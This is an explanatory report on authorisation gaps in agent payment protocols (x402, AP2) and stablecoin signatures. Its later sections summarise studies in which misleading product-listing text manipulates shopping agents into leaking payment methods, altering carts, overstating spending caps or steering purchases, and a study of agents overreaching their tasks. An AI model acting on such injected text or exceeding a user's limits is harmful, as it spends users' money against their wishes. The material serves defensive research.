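Suppose the user from the sneaker example pays in USDC instead of by card.

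| Limit in the mandates | Field in the signed payment | What the token contract enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Only Demo Merchant | `to` | The address, but not whether it belongs to Demo Merchant |
| At most $200 | `value`, set to $199 | A payment of exactly $199 |
| Expires at 03:12:37 | `validBefore` | The expiry, if the wallet copied it |
| One pair of gold sneakers | None | Nothing |
| The signed cart | None | Nothing |
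| One purchase | `nonce` | One payment for this signature, but not for the whole mandate |

If the wallet mistakenly signed for $2,000, the contract would move $2,000, because it has no copy of the $200 cap. The wallet therefore has to compare the payment with the mandate before it signs.

### The authority gap

In *Signed but Unbound*, from November 2026, You and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame define the authority gap by comparing two sets:

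```
authority gap = Auth(signature) \ Auth(mandate)
```

`Auth(signature)` contains every sequence of transactions that someone with the signature could get the blockchain to accept. `Auth(mandate)` contains every sequence that the mandate allows. The gap, `Auth(signature) \ Auth(mandate)`, contains every sequence that the signature permits but the mandate doesn't. If the gap is empty, the signature enforces the mandate exactly.

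The definition assumes that the agent, the merchant, the facilitator or anyone who intercepts the payment may be an attacker. The wallet's key, the token contract and the software that turns the mandate into a payment must be trustworthy.

A mandate here specifies one payment of an exact amount, along with the blockchain, coin, payer, merchant, time window, facilitator, order and cart. The gap doesn't include mistakes in the mandate itself, such as listing a size 9 instead of a size 10.

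### What each type of signature fixes

A wallet can authorise a stablecoin payment in several ways, and some give away much more control than others.

| Signed object | Who can receive the money | How much | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-20 approval | Anyone the spender chooses | Up to the approved amount, or unlimited | Until the user changes it |
| EIP-2612 permit | Anyone the spender chooses | Up to the approved amount, or unlimited | Until the user changes it |
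| EIP-3009 transfer | The signed address | The exact amount, once | Within the signed window |
| Permit2 transfer without a named recipient | Anyone the spender chooses | Up to the signed amount, once | Until the deadline |
| Permit2 transfer with a named recipient | The signed address, if the spender's code respects it | The exact amount, once, in x402's "exact" scheme | Within the signed window |
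| ERC-7710 delegation | Depends on its conditions | Depends on its conditions | Depends on its conditions |

ERC-20 is the common standard for tokens on Ethereum and similar networks. An approval under this standard gives another account, the spender, an allowance that it can withdraw later and send to any address.

An EIP-2612 permit creates the same allowance from a signature, so the user doesn't have to send a transaction or pay a network fee. As Lundfall explains in *ERC-2612* (2020), anyone can submit the permit until its deadline. The deadline doesn't apply to the allowance that the permit creates.

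*ERC-8255* (Salem, 2026) proposes allowances that expire after a maximum period set by the token contract. It keeps the permit's deadline separate from the allowance's expiry and calls for wallets to show users the difference. The proposal is still a draft, and only tokens that adopt it would have expiring allowances.

x402 uses Permit2, a shared contract from the crypto exchange Uniswap, for tokens that don't support EIP-3009. The user first approves Permit2, usually for an unlimited amount, and then signs individual payments. In the basic version, the signature names a spender, and the spender chooses the recipient.

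The wallet can fix the recipient by signing extra data called a witness. x402's *Scheme*, the technical specification for Ethereum-type networks, puts the merchant's address in the witness and names an x402 contract as the spender. That contract sends the money only to that address. Permit2 confirms that the user signed the witness but doesn't act on its contents, so a different contract could accept the same witness and ignore the address. The wallet therefore has to check that the spender is the genuine x402 contract.

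The "upto" version leaves the final amount open by design. Cantina's *Coinbase x402*, a security review, found that the user's signature covered the maximum but not the amount the facilitator charged. Cantina rated the finding low risk and lists it as fixed. In the version that You and colleagues later tested, only a facilitator named in the signature can collect the payment, but it can still choose any amount up to the maximum.

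McPeck, Finlay and colleagues proposed ERC-7710 in 2024. Under this draft standard, an account that runs its own code can let another account act for it. Conditions called caveats restrict the permission. MetaMask, a crypto wallet, gives the example of Alice letting Bob spend up to 100 USDC. If this cap is the only caveat, Bob can send the money to anyone at any time.

A safe delegation for shopping also needs a time limit and a fixed recipient, and it must permit only transfers. If it also permits approvals, the recipient could receive an allowance and use it to send the money to somebody else.

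x402 checks a delegation "entirely through simulation", which means that the facilitator tries out the intended payment without sending it. This is enough for the merchant, who wants to know whether the money will arrive. The user also needs to know what else the delegation permits, and a successful trial of one payment can't show that.

### A permit for 285.09 USDC

One test object from *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized*, the second Notre Dame paper from November 2026, shows how a payment can look correct and still be unsafe. The user had approved a payment of up to 285.09 USDC to one payee. The wallet then received a request to sign an EIP-2612 permit with these details:

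| | Mandate | What the permit displays | What the permit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | The approved address | The approved address, as spender | Transfers to any address |
| Amount | At most 285.09 USDC | 285.09 USDC | Up to 285.09 USDC in total |
| Expiry | 46.4 hours after signing | 30.8 hours after signing | Spending with no end date, once somebody has submitted the permit |

In the test, the full 285.09 USDC went to an unapproved address 31.9 days after signing, 30 days after the mandate had expired. This happened even though every displayed field fit the mandate and the permit's deadline was earlier than the mandate's.

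This can happen even if the payee is honest, because anyone who controls the payee's key can spend the allowance. A thief who stole the key a month later could use it. The user could cancel the allowance before then, but only if they knew it was still there.

Three common checks accepted the permit. The first compared the displayed fields, including the expiry, with the mandate. The second checked that each address was on an allowlist. The third simulated the permit and found nothing wrong, because creating an allowance doesn't change any balance. None of them verified who could receive the money or when the allowance would end.

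An EIP-3009 transfer with the same payee, amount and deadline would have been safe, because the contract would have paid only the approved address and rejected any attempt to submit the transfer after 30.8 hours.

### Nine limits and twelve ways to pay

*Signed but Unbound* compares the signature types more systematically. You and colleagues list nine limits that a payment could break:

| Limit | How a payment breaks it |
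|---|---|
| Payee | The money reaches somebody else |
| Single amount | One transfer is too large |
| Total | The transfers add up to too much |
| Expiry | A transfer takes place too late |
| Submitter | Somebody other than the chosen facilitator submits the payment |
| Order | The merchant accepts the payment for a different order at the same price |
| Blockchain | The transfer takes place on another network |
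| Leftover authority | More transfers are possible after the intended one |
| Cancellation | A transfer takes place after the user cancels |

The researchers used specifications and contract code to predict which limits each of 12 payment configurations enforces. They then tested the predictions on local copies of contract code from Base, the blockchain where most x402 payments settle. For each configuration, they generated 300 mandates and tried to break every limit.

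| Configuration | Limits left open | Who can submit | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-20 approval, exact amount | Payee, expiry, order | Spender | Not given |
| ERC-20 approval, unlimited | Payee, single amount, total, expiry, order, leftover authority | Spender | Not given |
| EIP-2612 permit | Payee, expiry, order | Spender | Not given |
| EIP-3009 transfer, x402's default | Submitter, order | Anyone | 78,553 |
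| EIP-3009, payee submits | Order | Merchant | 78,588 |
| Permit2 without a witness | Payee, order | Spender | 81,829 |
| Permit2 with an x402-style witness | Submitter, order | Anyone | 89,796 |
| Permit2 with a stricter witness | None | Facilitator | 91,408 |
| EIP-3009 transfer with the terms in the nonce | Submitter | Anyone | 78,553 |
| EIP-3009, payee submits, with the terms in the nonce | None | Merchant | 78,580 |
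| Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol | None | Facilitator | 151,358 |
| MandateLock | None | Facilitator | 98,084 |

Gas measures the computing work a transaction needs and determines the network fee. In every configuration, cancellation works only if it reaches the blockchain before the payment does.

All 31,800 trials matched the predictions, but all 300 mandates gave the same result for each combination of configuration and limit, so the researchers recommend reading the results as 106 separate checks. Each check tried only one way of breaking a limit, so the claim that no other way exists depends on the researchers' analysis of the code.

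The same four researchers wrote the predictions, the tests and the program that scored them. To reduce the risk of a shared mistake, they limited the scoring program to account balances and blockchain records. They also wrote their own two versions of Permit2 with a witness, so x402's real contract may behave differently.

The table suggests that x402 could let a merchant confirm which order a payment is for, without a new contract or extra gas. By default, the wallet chooses a random nonce, and the token contract checks only that it has not been used before. If the wallet instead used a hash of the mandate's terms as the nonce, the merchant could calculate the same hash from its own offer and check that the two match. The payment would still use 78,553 units of gas.

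Restricting who can submit the payment is harder. EIP-3009 has a second version of the transfer that only the payee can submit, but most merchants want a facilitator to submit payments for them. The facilitator can't act as the payee unless the money goes to it first. Alternatively, a contract can receive the money and forward it to the merchant.

Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol already enforces signed spending authorisations on stablecoin payments. It can also hold the money until the merchant is ready to collect it, and it supports refunds. These features partly explain why it uses almost twice as much gas as an ordinary EIP-3009 transfer.

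### Who could have submitted payments on Base

You et al. also checked which of these methods people use in real payments. They took 60 short samples from Base between 4 May and 16 November 2026, which contained 26,653 EIP-3009 authorisations for USDC. For 98.7% of them, anyone with a copy of the signature could have submitted the payment. Only 0.5% used the Commerce Payments Protocol, which restricts who can submit the payment and ties it to its terms.

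This sounds worse than it is, because a stranger who obtains such a signature can't steal the money. The payee and the amount are part of the signed text, so the stranger can only send the agreed sum to the agreed merchant. They also can't submit the payment twice. There are three other ways in which they could cause trouble:

- They could submit the payment before the facilitator does. The facilitator's own attempt would then fail, and the merchant might refuse to deliver although it had received the money.
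- They could delay the payment until shortly before it expires. Half of the payments that the researchers could decode had at least 296 seconds left when they settled, and 0.6% had more than 30 days.
- They could present one payment as payment for two orders at the same price. This works only if the merchant checks the payee and amount but doesn't record which nonce belongs to which order.

To measure how often the third problem could arise, the researchers looked for payments that such a merchant couldn't tell apart. In samples of equal length, 40.1% of the payments overlapped with another that had the same payer, payee and amount. Merchants that record nonces can distinguish them. The researchers examined only what a holder could do, and didn't observe anyone causing these problems.

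The median payment was also only about half a cent, and 99% of payments were below a dollar, which suggests that agents and other programs were mostly buying data or computing services. A stranger would gain little by interfering with such a payment, but a merchant that wrongly refused a $199 order would cause a real dispute.

The sample can't show how often wallets sign approvals and ordinary permits, which are more dangerous, because the researchers searched for a record that the USDC contract creates only for EIP-3009 payments. Coinbase's facilitator also submitted most of the decoded payments, so the figures largely reflect one company's system. When the researchers excluded that company, the share of payments that anyone could submit was still 98.8%.

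### How MandateLock enforces the mandate

MandateLock is a small contract that You and colleagues designed to close the authority gap for a single, immediate payment. For a $199 pair of sneakers, it would work like this:

1. The wallet hashes the terms of the mandate, including the merchant, amount, time window, facilitator, order number and cart. It uses this hash as the nonce.
2. The wallet signs an EIP-3009 payment of $199 to MandateLock, using the version that only the payee can submit.
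3. The facilitator sends the terms and the signature to MandateLock.
4. MandateLock checks the coin, the facilitator and the time. It then calculates the hash again and asks the token contract for the money.
5. The token contract pays MandateLock, which forwards the full $199 to the merchant in the same transaction.
6. The merchant calculates the hash from its own offer and compares it with the hash in MandateLock's record of the payment.

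If somebody changes the merchant's address, the amount or the order in step 3, MandateLock calculates a different hash. The user never signed a payment with that hash as its nonce, so the token contract rejects the transfer. The transfer and the forwarding succeed or fail together, so the money can't get stuck between them.

In tests on USDC's contract code, MandateLock rejected all 10,800 payments with altered terms. Of another 1,200 attempts with the original terms, it accepted the 233 that came from a permitted account at a permitted time. All 100 signatures tested from two existing signing programs also worked.

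The paper proves mathematically that MandateLock enforces the mandate. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find two sets of terms with the same hash, and that USDC's contract keeps behaving as it does now. Circle can upgrade that contract, so the last assumption could stop being true. The proof covers only ordinary accounts with a single key, because accounts that run their own code may check signatures differently.

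MandateLock uses 25% more gas than an EIP-3009 payment that the merchant submits itself. At November 2026 prices, this adds about $0.00018, which is negligible for a purchase such as a pair of sneakers. But for the median payment on Base, the network fee would rise from 13% of the payment to 16%. The facilitator pays the fee but would presumably have to recover the cost.

A larger drawback is that the wallet's approval screen no longer shows the merchant. The signed recipient is MandateLock, so MetaMask 13.33.0 displayed MandateLock's address. Changing the order changed only the nonce on the screen, a 32-byte hash from which few users could recognise their purchase.

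You et al. prove that this problem is unavoidable when a facilitator submits an EIP-3009 payment, nobody else may submit it, and the merchant has an ordinary account. In that case, the signed recipient has to be a separate contract. A merchant could avoid the problem by running its own receiving contract. The stricter Permit2 version also keeps the merchant's address in the signed data, but it requires a standing approval for Permit2, which phishing attacks already exploit.

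A wallet could also solve the problem by receiving the full mandate with the payment request. The wallet would hash the mandate, check that the result matches the nonce, and show the merchant, amount and order. It has to do most of this anyway, because MandateLock can only enforce the terms that the wallet put into the hash.

MandateLock doesn't support spending up to a cap, repeated payments or refunds. Circle could also stop all payments through it by blocking its address.

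### Why a safe payment needs a payee, a cap and an expiry

MandateLock enforces the terms after the wallet signs, while *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* examines what the wallet should refuse to sign.

Under the paper's definition of a mandate, the user approves a coin, a blockchain, a list of payees, a maximum total and a time window, and any series of payments within those limits is acceptable. This is looser than the definition in *Signed but Unbound*, which does not allow a payment to be split.

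You and colleagues prove a theorem about 13 types of signed object. If a mandate has a fixed list of payees, a cap and an expiry time, an object that can move the user's money is safe only if it meets three conditions:

- It fixes who can receive the money.
- It limits the total amount.
- It permits payments only within the mandate's time window.

The main idea of the proof is that an object allows payments the user didn't approve unless it restricts the recipient, total and timing. If it doesn't fix the recipient, its holder can pay somebody who isn't on the list. If it doesn't limit the total, the holder can exceed the cap. If it permits payments outside the time window, the holder can pay too early or too late. The object's values, coin and blockchain must also match the mandate.

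Some types of authorisation are therefore unsafe for this purpose, whatever their fields contain. ERC-20 approvals and EIP-2612 permits fail because the spender chooses the recipient and the allowance has no expiry. Permit2 transfers without a trusted witness fail because they don't fix the recipient. EIP-3009 transfers, Permit2 transfers with the right witness, and delegations with the right caveats can be safe.

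This result assumes that the payee might misuse an allowance or lose its key. If the user trusts the payee to receive the money and use it freely, some Permit2 objects that name the payee as spender become acceptable. Ordinary ERC-20 allowances still fail because they don't expire.

An exception also covers approvals and permits that name Permit2 itself as the spender. Permit2 moves money only after the user signs again, so such an approval can't pay anyone on its own. x402 uses these approvals to set up a wallet, and a checker that refused every permit would block them.

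### The Closure checker

Closure is the researchers' program for applying this theorem inside a wallet. Before the wallet signs, Closure calculates the object's "footprint", which describes everything the object could do:

```
footprint = blockchain, coin,
            possible recipients R,
            maximum total A,
            possible payment times T

sign if the blockchain and coin match the mandate,
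        every recipient in R is an approved payee,
        A is no more than the cap,
        and T is within the mandate's time window
```

Closure refuses the 285.09 USDC permit and reports two problems: R, the set of possible recipients, contains every address, and T, the period when the money can be spent, has no end. For an EIP-3009 transfer of the same amount, R contains only the payee's address, and T ends at the signed expiry time.

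Closure calculates these footprints using a list of trusted contracts and a rule for each. It refuses any object that relies on a contract that isn't on the list, so an outdated list can block a legitimate payment but doesn't let a dangerous one through. For example, Closure would probably refuse payments through MandateLock until somebody added a rule for it, because the signed recipient isn't an approved payee.

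To test the program, You and colleagues generated 2,130 objects, some correct and some with a particular mistake. Other software then tried many ways of using each object on a local blockchain. It found a payment outside the mandate for 1,680 objects and none for the other 450.

| Check | Unsafe objects accepted, out of 1,680 |
|---|---|
| Simulating the intended payment | 840 |
| Simulation, plus a search for leftover allowances | 630 |
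| Comparing the payee, amount, coin and blockchain | 570 |
| The same comparison, plus the expiry | 295 |
| An address allowlist, plus limits on the amount, coin and blockchain | 646 |
| Fields and expiry, but only for types of object that can be safe | 175 |
| Closure | 0 |

Closure also accepted all 450 safe objects, while the address allowlist wrongly refused 108 of them.

A wallet that combined a field check with an allowlist would still miss some unsafe objects, since 265 passed both the comparison with expiry and the allowlist. Some were much more dangerous than others. Ninety were permits and Permit2 objects, like the one for 285.09 USDC, that let somebody redirect the money, spend it too late or both. Another 90 allowed a payment before the mandate had started, and 30 were pairs of payments that could charge the user twice. The remaining 55 broke a limit only slightly, for example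 by one second or a few millionths of a dollar.

Users also couldn't reliably tell from the amount on screen how much they could lose. If a bug makes an EIP-3009 payment a trillion times too large, the payment fails because the user doesn't have enough money, but the same bug in an allowance lets the spender take the user's whole balance.

Closure's perfect score warrants some caution because the researchers wrote the checker, chose the mistakes and wrote most of the software that looked for unsafe payments. They also generated the test objects instead of collecting them from real wallets, and used a substitute for the USDC contract in the main test. The results therefore show which mistakes each check can catch, but not how often agents or merchants make them.

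To find errors they might have missed, the researchers used a separate testing tool that chose its own sequences of actions for 71 of the objects. It found a bad payment for 49 of the 56 unsafe objects and none for any that Closure had accepted. Most of the seven it missed required an exact time or amount. The researchers also weakened Closure's rules in 22 ways, and their tests detected 21 of the changes. The other change had no effect on any decision.

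Closure and the test software gave different results several times during development. In one case, the test software had left out the caveats of every delegation. The researchers report that the test software was wrong each time and that they never changed Closure to match its results. The two Notre Dame papers have the same four authors, so they don't provide independent support for each other.

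In a smaller test, the researchers added Closure to x402's standard software and used a copy of Circle's real USDC code. The buyer had approved up to 25 USDC for one shop. On the Permit2 route, Closure refused to sign a 26 USDC payment to that shop, even though the x402 software's own limit was 40 USDC and the buyer had enough money. A 25 USDC payment went through.

Closure typically takes at most 12 microseconds per decision, so speed shouldn't keep wallets from using it. Giving it the right mandate is harder, because the wallet first needs a trusted register of merchants' addresses and a way to convert ordinary currency into an amount of a particular coin.

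With closure, the wallet still needs to keep a running total, because the guarantee covers only one signed object or a pair that the wallet checks together. Two $199 payments requested an hour apart under a $200 mandate would each pass unless the wallet lowered the cap after the first.

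## Purchases that satisfy every limit and are still wrong

A wallet can refuse a payment that falls outside the mandate, but it can't tell whether a payment within the limits is for something the user wanted. AP2 accepts that agents will make some bad purchases and relies on the mandate to limit the damage. Its safety argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers will sometimes manipulate shopping agents.
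2. The mandate contains limits.
3. Those limits express what the user wants.
4. Verifiers enforce the limits.
5. Therefore, the worst possible loss is bounded.

The protocol's security guidance assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". It concludes that checking constraints keeps the worst "financial and logical impacts" of a manipulated agent "strictly bounded".

Enforced limits cap the user's financial loss even if they don't express what the user wants. If a mandate permits one payment of up to $200 and every verifier enforces that, the user can't lose more than $200, even if the agent buys a garden chair instead of shoes. But whether the limits keep the agent to the right item and merchant depends on how well they express what the user wants.

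### Merchant text that changes the purchase

In September 2026, Louck and colleagues tested how easily merchants can manipulate a shopping agent. They ran version 0.2.0 of AP2's sample software with fictional customers and put misleading text in product listings. The text could change three parts of a purchase.

| What the text changed | Effect | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment lookup | The agent requested another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 trials |
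| Cart | The signed cart had an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 trials |
| Product choice | The agent recommended a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 trials |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the default model for AP2's sample agents, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is its successor. The older model was harder to mislead about products; attempts to do so succeeded 23.3% of the time.

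These rates don't show how often an ordinary listing would mislead an agent, because the researchers rewrote the text to make it more effective. The success rate for payment lookups rose from 32% to 60% and then 90% over three rounds, with the same model and scoring. A dishonest merchant could refine its listings in the same way.

The payment lookup reveals a description such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", which is a privacy breach but not enough to make a payment. No constraint can prevent it, because the lookup happens before there is a cart or a mandate to check. Louck and colleagues say the protocol's vendor accepted their report as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to it.

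The listing can change the lookup or the cart only by giving the agent an instruction, and developers can train models to ignore instructions from strangers. A false factual claim, for example about which products are available, is enough to change the product choice. Training models to resist false claims is harder, because an agent can't shop without relying on some of the facts in product listings.

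### Resistance varies between models

When Louck and colleagues repeated the product-choice test on 17 Google models, the success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%. It was 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 often checked availability with the merchant, suggested a third product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Every attempt against Gemini 2.5 Pro initially seemed to fail, but a length limit had cut off its replies before it named a product. With a higher limit, 61.9% of attempts succeeded.

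The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant. It rejected a misleading sentence in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it read the same sentence on a web page. Three other sentences had the same effect in 7, 11 and 12 of 12 trials, while a page without any such claim never changed the recommendation. These samples are too small for precise rates, but they suggest that the assistant is better protected against misleading claims in what users type than in what it reads while shopping.

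Attackers can therefore manipulate most of the models tested. The result for Claude Opus 5 suggests that training can reduce the problem, although an attacker might find wording that works better on that model. A credential provider can't choose which model a customer's agent uses, so it still needs limits that work when the model fails.

### Mandates without limits

The bounded-loss argument fails if the mandate contains no limits. Louck and colleagues found that only one of the two sample shopping agents in AP2 version 0.2.0 filled in constraints.

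| Sample agent | Constraints in its mandates |
|---|---|
| For purchases with the user present | None |
| For purchases while the user is absent | A list of allowed payees and an amount range |

The software doesn't treat the missing limits as an error. According to the researchers, the tests in AP2's development kit show that an empty list of constraints produces no violations.

This is less serious when the user is present, because the user approves a closed mandate with an exact price and merchant, which leaves no range for constraints to narrow. However, the user then becomes the main protection against a wrong product. If the agent says the cheaper shoes are unavailable, the user may believe it and approve the expensive pair.

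Missing limits are more dangerous when the user is absent. Constraints are optional in AP2, and no rule requires a verifier to reject an open mandate that lacks a spending cap. An agent with such a mandate could spend as much as the card or account allowed.

A credential provider could fix this by refusing open payment mandates that lack a cap, a payee list or an expiry time. This rule would be stricter than AP2's but easy to check in code.

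### How a $200 cap permits the wrong $199 purchase

Suppose a user wants running shoes for everyday training and approves a mandate to buy one pair from Demo Merchant for up to $200. The mandate lists two acceptable products, a $120 training shoe and a $199 racing shoe. The user prefers the training shoe but would accept the racing shoe if the training shoe were sold out. The training shoe is falsely listed as sold out, so the agent buys the racing shoe.

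| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is $199 within the $200 cap? | Yes |
| Is Demo Merchant an allowed payee? | Yes |
| Is the racing shoe on the product list? | Yes |
| Does the signed cart match the payment? | Yes |
| Is the mandate still valid? | Yes |
| Is this the pair the user wanted? | No verifier can check |

The merchant can sign the cart honestly, because it is selling the racing shoes for $199. The false claim affected only the choice between two permitted products. The user loses $79 if the shoes are still useful, or up to $199 if they aren't and the merchant refuses a return.

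A $130 cap or a mandate for only the training shoe would have prevented this purchase. But with either limit, the user would have got no shoes if the training shoe really had sold out. Even a mandate for a single product could have authorised the wrong purchase if the agent had listed the wrong product in its draft.

The AP2 mandate still kept the user's loss below the $200 they had agreed to risk, whereas a hijacked agent with a stored card could have spent up to the credit limit. But the cap applies to each mandate, not to the attacker's total gain. A merchant that misled 10,000 agents into spending an extra $79 each would collect $790,000 without exceeding any cap.

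Louck and colleagues also calculated what AP2's payee and amount limits would have stopped. They took the successful manipulations from tests on 27 models and ran them through the checks in AP2's development kit.

| Manipulation | Successful cases | What the limits would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Payment goes to another merchant | 634 | The payee list rejects all of them |
| Price rises from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A cap at the original price rejects all of them |
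| Cart includes an unrequested item at the same total price | 597 | The cap accepts all of them |
| Agent chooses a more expensive product | 567 | A tight cap rejects all of them, but a generous one may not |

Many of the attacks on the sample with empty constraints would therefore have failed if the constraints had been filled in. AP2's product list, which this calculation left out, should also block the unrequested items, unless the merchant sells the shoes and the extra item under one product code.

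### What A-VIP checks

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called AP2 Verified-Intent Protection (A-VIP). Its main checks compare parts of the purchase with one another instead of looking for suspicious text. A merchant can reword a misleading description, but that doesn't change the difference between two amounts, such as $349 and $401.

Under A-VIP, the agent can't request another customer's payment methods because it can't name a customer in the payment lookup. It sends the identifier of its current session, and the credential provider works out which customer is logged in. The provider then returns a single-use token tied to that session, the cart and the merchant.

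For the cart, A-VIP keeps a record of the products and prices that the merchant displayed. It accepts the signed cart only if:

- every item appeared in the listing at the same price and in the same currency
- the quantity is no higher than the user requested
- the total equals the sum of the lines
- the payment goes to the merchant that displayed the product

In tests, these checks rejected all seven types of altered cart and produced no false alarms. Tax, shipping and discounts can pass as separate lines if the merchant displayed them or the user authorised them. The cart check itself typically takes 0.04 milliseconds.

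The cart check depends on who records the listing. The researchers assume that the shopping agent is honest and saves an accurate copy, while AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. A deployment would therefore need to make the copy with ordinary code that the language model cannot interfere with.

Neither check detects a manipulated product choice, because the cart contains a real product at its displayed price. The structural checks rejected none of the 68 purchases in which this manipulation succeeded. A-VIP instead compares the price with that of the cheapest product that seems to meet the request. If the chosen product costs more and the user hasn't set a budget, A-VIP asks the user to confirm. This rule flagged all 68.

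| Manipulation | A-VIP's response |
|---|---|
| Requesting another customer's payment methods | Blocks it |
| Altering the cart | Blocks it |
| Steering the agent to a more expensive product | Asks the user |
| Steering the agent to an equally cheap but unsuitable product | Does nothing |

Finding the cheapest suitable product can be difficult. Software can select the cheapest shoe in size 10, but it can't easily determine which of two shoes will be more comfortable. If the user cares about comfort, A-VIP may ask about a good choice just because it costs more.

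### Why a budget reduces confirmation requests

The researchers measured how often A-VIP asked these unnecessary questions, using 24 legitimate requests where the more expensive product was the right choice. It asked for confirmation in all 16 cases without a budget and in none of the eight with one. A-VIP treats a budget as permission to spend up to that amount, so a $199 purchase under a $200 budget doesn't need another approval.

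Louck and colleagues' conclusion that a stated budget reduces interruptions without weakening protection seems too optimistic. In the running shoe example, the user has a $200 budget and the agent buys the $199 pair because of a false claim. Under the rule as described, A-VIP wouldn't ask the user about this purchase either. The eight test requests with a budget were all legitimate, so they don't show whether the rule catches manipulation within a budget.

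Two price limits would work better than one. For example, the agent could buy shoes for up to $130 on its own, ask before buying anything above that, and never spend more than $200. It could still buy the training shoe while the user was asleep, but it would need approval for the racing shoe. Visa already lets users set an amount above which the agent has to ask. AP2 could come close with a $130 open mandate and direct approval for anything more expensive.

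### Threats to the limits and to their enforcement

Even well-chosen limits work only if verifiers enforce them. An agent may be able to reuse a mandate, and some stablecoin signatures permit more than the mandate does. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues published a catalogue of 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight of them high risk.

| High-risk threat | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Misleading context before signing | The agent drafts a mandate that serves the merchant |
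| Altered tool data | The mandate has the wrong limits, or a payment firm makes the wrong decision |
| Drift in an agent's instructions | An update weakens the agent's own check of the mandate |
| Confusion between tool servers | Purchase data goes to the wrong company |
| Confusion about the caller's role | A merchant can use functions meant for the credential provider |
| Downgrade of the protocol | The purchase uses an older version with fewer protections |
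| False risk information | Payment firms skip an extra identity check |
| Poor separation between customers of a shared platform | One merchant obtains a payment token meant for another |

The first three mainly affect the contents of the mandate, while the others can weaken the checks around it. None requires the attacker to forge a signature.

The risk also depends on how companies deploy AP2. The researchers compare five designs:

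- one shopping agent and one merchant agent
- the same two agents, each with its own tool server
- a team of agents on each side
- a marketplace that represents several sellers
- a shopping agent and a merchant agent that share a tool server

If the agent and the merchant share a tool server, a compromised server can influence both sides of the purchase. This removes some of the independence that AP2 relies on when the merchant checks the agent.

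To score each threat, Aviv and colleagues average a standard software vulnerability score with a score for risks specific to AI agents. They then multiply by 0.97 because they have demonstrated the attacks but haven't observed them in real use. For misleading context before signing, the calculation is:

```
(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2
```

A score of 7 or more counts as high. Eight other experts applied the same scoring rules to a sample of 25 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same risk band as the original. This shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but not that the scores predict real losses. The scores also assume that companies have added no defences of their own.

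The researchers demonstrated all eight high-risk threats, but only on their own testbed. The tests show that each attack is possible when a system has the relevant weakness, but not how many companies will have that weakness or how often attackers will exploit it. They also didn't measure whether card networks or issuers would stop the resulting payments.

### When the agent writes the limits

Aviv and colleagues' camera demonstration, in which the mandate lacked a payee list, also shows how a spending cap can be set too high before the user signs. The user asks to spend no more than $50, but the dishonest merchant gets the agent to draft a mandate for up to $80. The agent's software should warn the user about the difference, but an update has weakened that check. The approval screen describes the extra $30 as headroom for checkout, and the user signs. The merchant then sells the same camera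 for $80, and every verifier accepts the purchase.

The user requested a $50 limit, but the agent drafted an $80 limit, and the signature protects the $80 limit. The researchers' catalogue also includes agents that fill in missing limits without asking and approval screens whose summary differs from the signed text.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and reject any maximum above the user's limit. This check requires the trusted surface to know the user's original limit. If the agent supplies it, a hijacked agent could report $80 as both the limit and the maximum. A safer design would let the user type the maximum directly into the trusted surface.

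### Do users notice what they approve?

A user study suggests that people often approve purchases they didn't request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise a simulated agent. Over a scripted day, the agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group reviewed every action, and another saw only the actions that a language model had flagged. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money.

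| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of questions | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| People who approved $12 travel insurance when asked | 12 of 34 | 22 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| People who approved a $25 airport lounge pass when asked | 11 of 34 | 17 of 44 | 19 of 31 |

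Setting rules in advance gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

The main reason is that most of the rules only required the agent to ask the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money. When the agent asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked.

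It is unclear why people with rules approved more purchases. Only those who had chosen "ask" saw the questions about money, but this explains little of the difference. If the other four participants had also been asked and had all refused the insurance, the approval rate would still have been 54%, compared with 35% in the group asked to approve every action.

Yan's results may not apply directly to mandates. The participants weren't spending their own money, and some may have thought travel insurance was a good idea even though the task didn't include it. Yan also recruited extra people for the group with rules after the initial random assignment. Most importantly, the rules couldn't specify an amount, a shop or a product. A mandate for one flight would automatically block a cart with added insurance. But if the agent then asked the user to approve the new cart, the study suggests many people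 would agree.

Yan's study also weakens the case for confirmation requests as a defence. Even the most protective method in the study let through about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. A-VIP flagged every manipulated product choice in its tests, but those tests didn't measure whether people would refuse the purchase.

### Tighter limits without constant questions

Narrow limits cause more interruptions. A mandate for one shoe at one shop needs a new approval if the shoe sells out, while a mandate for any shoe at any shop doesn't. Users who are asked to approve every small change may grant broader permission instead.

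Better choices on the approval screen may help. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested a permission system called ConLeash in *Options, Not Clicks*. It offers users a choice of broader or narrower limits. For example, instead of letting an agent send any email, a user can restrict the recipients and attachments. ConLeash then allows actions within those limits and asks the user again when the agent tries to go beyond them.

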